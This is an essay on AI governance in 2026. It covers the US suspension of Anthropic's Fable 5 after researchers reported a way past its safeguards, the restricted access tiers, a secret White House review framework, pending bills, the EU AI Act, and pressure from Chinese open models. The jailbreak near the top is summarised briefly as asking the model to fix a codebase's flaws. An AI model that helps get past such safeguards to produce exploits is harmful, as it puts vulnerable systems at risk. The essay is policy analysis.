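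The directive followed the report by Amazon's researchers on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if models were generally recalled over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly every new release in the industry would stop.

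Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risk beyond those that public models already pose (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government has not published the directive, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers, although Altman had planned to open it to everyone that day. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told officials who the customers were, but O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve them. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

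That same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off. This order makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the classifiers. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained its new classifier by then and had made several promises to the government:

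- It would give officials earlier access to models and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would report significant jailbreaks quickly.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.

OpenAI got permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

These measures gave some labs an advantage over others, which a rule that binds every lab should not do. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable 5 was unavailable, and Fable 5 was back on sale for about a week while most customers could not get GPT-5.6. Officials held back both companies' newest general models at the same time for only about five days. They also began with the lab whose public safeguards were probably the strictest, which gave other labs little reason to copy its caution.

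The suspension showed how quickly a government can get a lab to comply. OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked within two weeks of seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the export controls an implicit threat to all future models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise described an involuntary approval system.

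In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including through the restricted tiers Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a lab that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may voluntarily agree to much of what officials ask.

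### What process applies in December 2026?

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Axios described its contents in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer is to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a secure environment and log who uses it. The framework leaves out open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are public.

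Even the companies covered by the White House's AI framework may not know exactly what it requires. Axios reported in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the White House let them see the final version at a meeting but not copy or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

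The secrecy makes the framework less useful for holding a restriction in place. A lab can't trust its competitors to follow a rule it can't read, and customers and journalists can't point out a breach. Secrecy also favours large companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs were unhappy at being shut out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published.

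On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of the four covers who may use a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an auditor by the end of the year, and set 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

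A lab with a new frontier model is expected to show it to the government first, under terms the public can't read. No known rule requires the lab to wait for permission or to keep any function in a restricted tier. But the Commerce Department has not publicly given up the power it used in June, and a lab planning to give more users access to its model's hacking functions would have to consider that.

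It is unclear how much say officials still have over individual users. Anthropic reviews applicants for its Specialized Access level with the government, but it aims to decide on individual applicants for the lowest level within two days, which leaves officials little time to approve each one. Penn, the Anthropic executive, said in November that the company was admitting more firms to Mythos, in the United States and abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

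The government also has few people to judge whether a tier is safe to open. Its testing centre, CAISI (now renamed CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A weak testing centre could approve something dangerous, or block something harmless because of a report it can't evaluate.

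### Did the suspension drive customers to Chinese models?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the directive. Its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models", according to *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the suspension can't have prompted its development. The suspension may have influenced the release date, and it certainly made the model easier to promote. R Street also says GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as the leading American models.

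The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55% of usage in January to 33% in June, Dawn reported. Price is a better explanation for most of this decline than the directive, which came more than five months into the period. If the share had fallen at a steady rate from the start of January to the end of June, only about 2 of the 22 percentage points would have come after 12 June.

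The growth of open-weight models on Vercel between April and August is more consistent with the suspension having had an effect, but Z.ai and Moonshot also released strong new models in those months. Both platforms also serve developers who can switch models easily, so their figures probably overstate how much ordinary businesses switched.

The lasting effect may be to change how companies plan. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that relying on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. A company that keeps a second supplier ready can more easily leave the first for other reasons, including refusals. That would increase the loss a lab suffers when it restricts access and a competitor opens it, and this loss most affects how much trust is needed to sustain restriction. A government that intervenes unpredictably could therefore weaken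 the restriction it wants to protect.

### Would any law require a restricted tier?

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills on frontier AI, and none had become law by early December. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring restricted tiers, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could approve a version like Fable for the public and a version like Mythos only for vetted users. To keep the restriction in place, though, the requirement would also have to cover changes in who may use an existing model, because a lab can open its restricted tier to more users without releasing anything new.

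Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her revised version would expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new models. Transformer notes that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Developers would probably not be liable when a customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone, and such attacks are the main danger in opening a tier.

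Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. These measures concern how labs develop models more than whom they sell them to.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress does cover release, but it sets a high bar for government action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The June suspension would almost certainly have failed that test. The government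 might also struggle to stop a lab from opening access to its hacking functions, because it would have to prove the danger before any serious attack had happened.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A lab that wrote a restricted tier into its framework would have to keep the tier, or publish a revised framework and explain the change. The law doesn't require labs to restrict access, but it makes a voluntary commitment to do so somewhat harder to break. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, and to report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, far less than Anthropic might earn by opening access.

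The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. An accompanying code of practice lists limiting a model to vetted users as one way to reduce risk. Labs can choose other ways, so the EU doesn't require restricted access in general, though it could impose it in a particular case.

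| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could it keep a tier restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, if approval can depend on who gets access |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Only by blocking a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only by blocking a dangerous model |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Not directly, since it mainly concerns development |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Only through a court, for an imminent catastrophe |
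| California's law | In force | Only if the lab's own framework promises it |
| New York's law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No general requirement |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by an order about a particular model |

Congress is likely to be more active from January, when Democrats take control with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, so a new law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. According to the September accord that Trump signed, it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. But those steps are audits and internal controls, so a law that copied them would leave each lab free to open its restricted tier.

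### Who should decide?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the government involved, but not in the way it acted in June. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a temporary step but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After the suspension, it also said the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November.

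Their position fits the game theory, since a lab that wants to keep its tier closed but fears losing customers has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. A lab that hopes to burden smaller competitors also has good reason to ask for one. Sacks suspects the second motive, and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had earlier blamed Amodei for alarming Washington about Mythos, but conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

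Anthropic's own draft gives less reason to suspect regulatory capture than the secret framework does. According to Baker Botts, the plan behind the draft applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, so small competitors would avoid its costs. The framework gives a few large companies a private understanding with the government while others don't know the rules. A restriction on exploit-writing could still help large labs if smaller ones couldn't afford the vetting it required.

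Supporters of open models doubt that restricting access accomplishes much. R Street argues that a limit on one provider controls who has easy access to a capability, but not the capability itself. It cites two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, that reported results comparable to Mythos Preview's using older, publicly available models. That understates what the restriction achieved, since recognising a flaw is easier than writing an exploit for it. R Street is more persuasive about reliability. A developer in Jakarta or São Paulo has little reason to build on a model that officials in Washington can switch off.

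Foreign governments share the labs' worry but have less influence. The June directive was based on nationality, so it applied to an allied government's security agency as much as to a hostile government's. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treated the American measures as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and control the technology without another government's permission. An excluded government can respond by supporting its own developers or using open models, and either would add suppliers to the market.

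### Can a national rule hold without China?

American law can stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from undercutting one another, but not Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing a model. The analysis firm RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on American models could let Chinese companies outsell American ones abroad. A US ban on using Chinese models would not solve the problem, because criminals would ignore it and defenders such as Hugging Face would lose a tool.

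However, a national rule can be useful for a few months without China's cooperation. In 2026 the first models with the most advanced hacking skills all came from American labs, and open models took about four to seven months to catch up. During that time, the main threat to a restriction was that another American lab would open its restricted tier to more users, which American law can prevent. The law would protect defenders' head start but would not lengthen it.

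A law could also keep a restriction in place too long. When labs hold back only because rivals threaten to widen access in response, the restriction weakens as an outside supplier gets closer to offering a comparable model. A legal penalty deters labs just as strongly after that supplier has arrived, when the restriction mostly hinders American defenders and companies. Encryption controls stayed in force for years under those conditions. A law on AI could avoid this by ending each restriction after a fixed period, or when officials find that a comparable model is freely available, as the satellite rule does.

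China could make American restrictions last longer by limiting its own open releases. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, points out that the Chinese government already decides which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. Like the United States, China has reason to fear exploits, since its hospitals and banks also run software with unpatched flaws. Dawn reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects China to want the most capable models kept closed if they prove dangerous. R Street wrote that Beijing appeared to be considering restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

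There is little sign that it has gone further. Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their models' parameters after the suspension, and Z.ai described its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 as its own decision. No public order is known to have stopped a Chinese company from releasing an open model because of the model's hacking capabilities. Officials could have privately discouraged a release without outsiders learning of it.

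The Chinese government has reasons to let the releases continue. China's open models win users abroad while American models are expensive or unavailable, and each foreign company that builds on them depends less on the United States. If China alone stopped its companies, it would give up that advantage while American labs kept selling. The two governments are in much the same position as two labs deciding whether to restrict. Each might accept a limit if the other did, but neither has shown that it would, and because the American framework exempts open models, the United States has little to offer in return.

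Even a partial Chinese limit would help. In the earlier example of labs that take three months to match one another, restriction held without any law as long as the average wait for an outside supplier was longer than 13 months. If the Chinese government made companies hold back the parameters of their best hacking models for eight months, a lag of five months would become about 13. The companies could still sell hosted versions during the delay, with their own classifiers and vetting, so they would lose less than under a ban. But the limit would work only if every capable Chinese developer complied, because no government could take back a model's parameters once a developer had published them.
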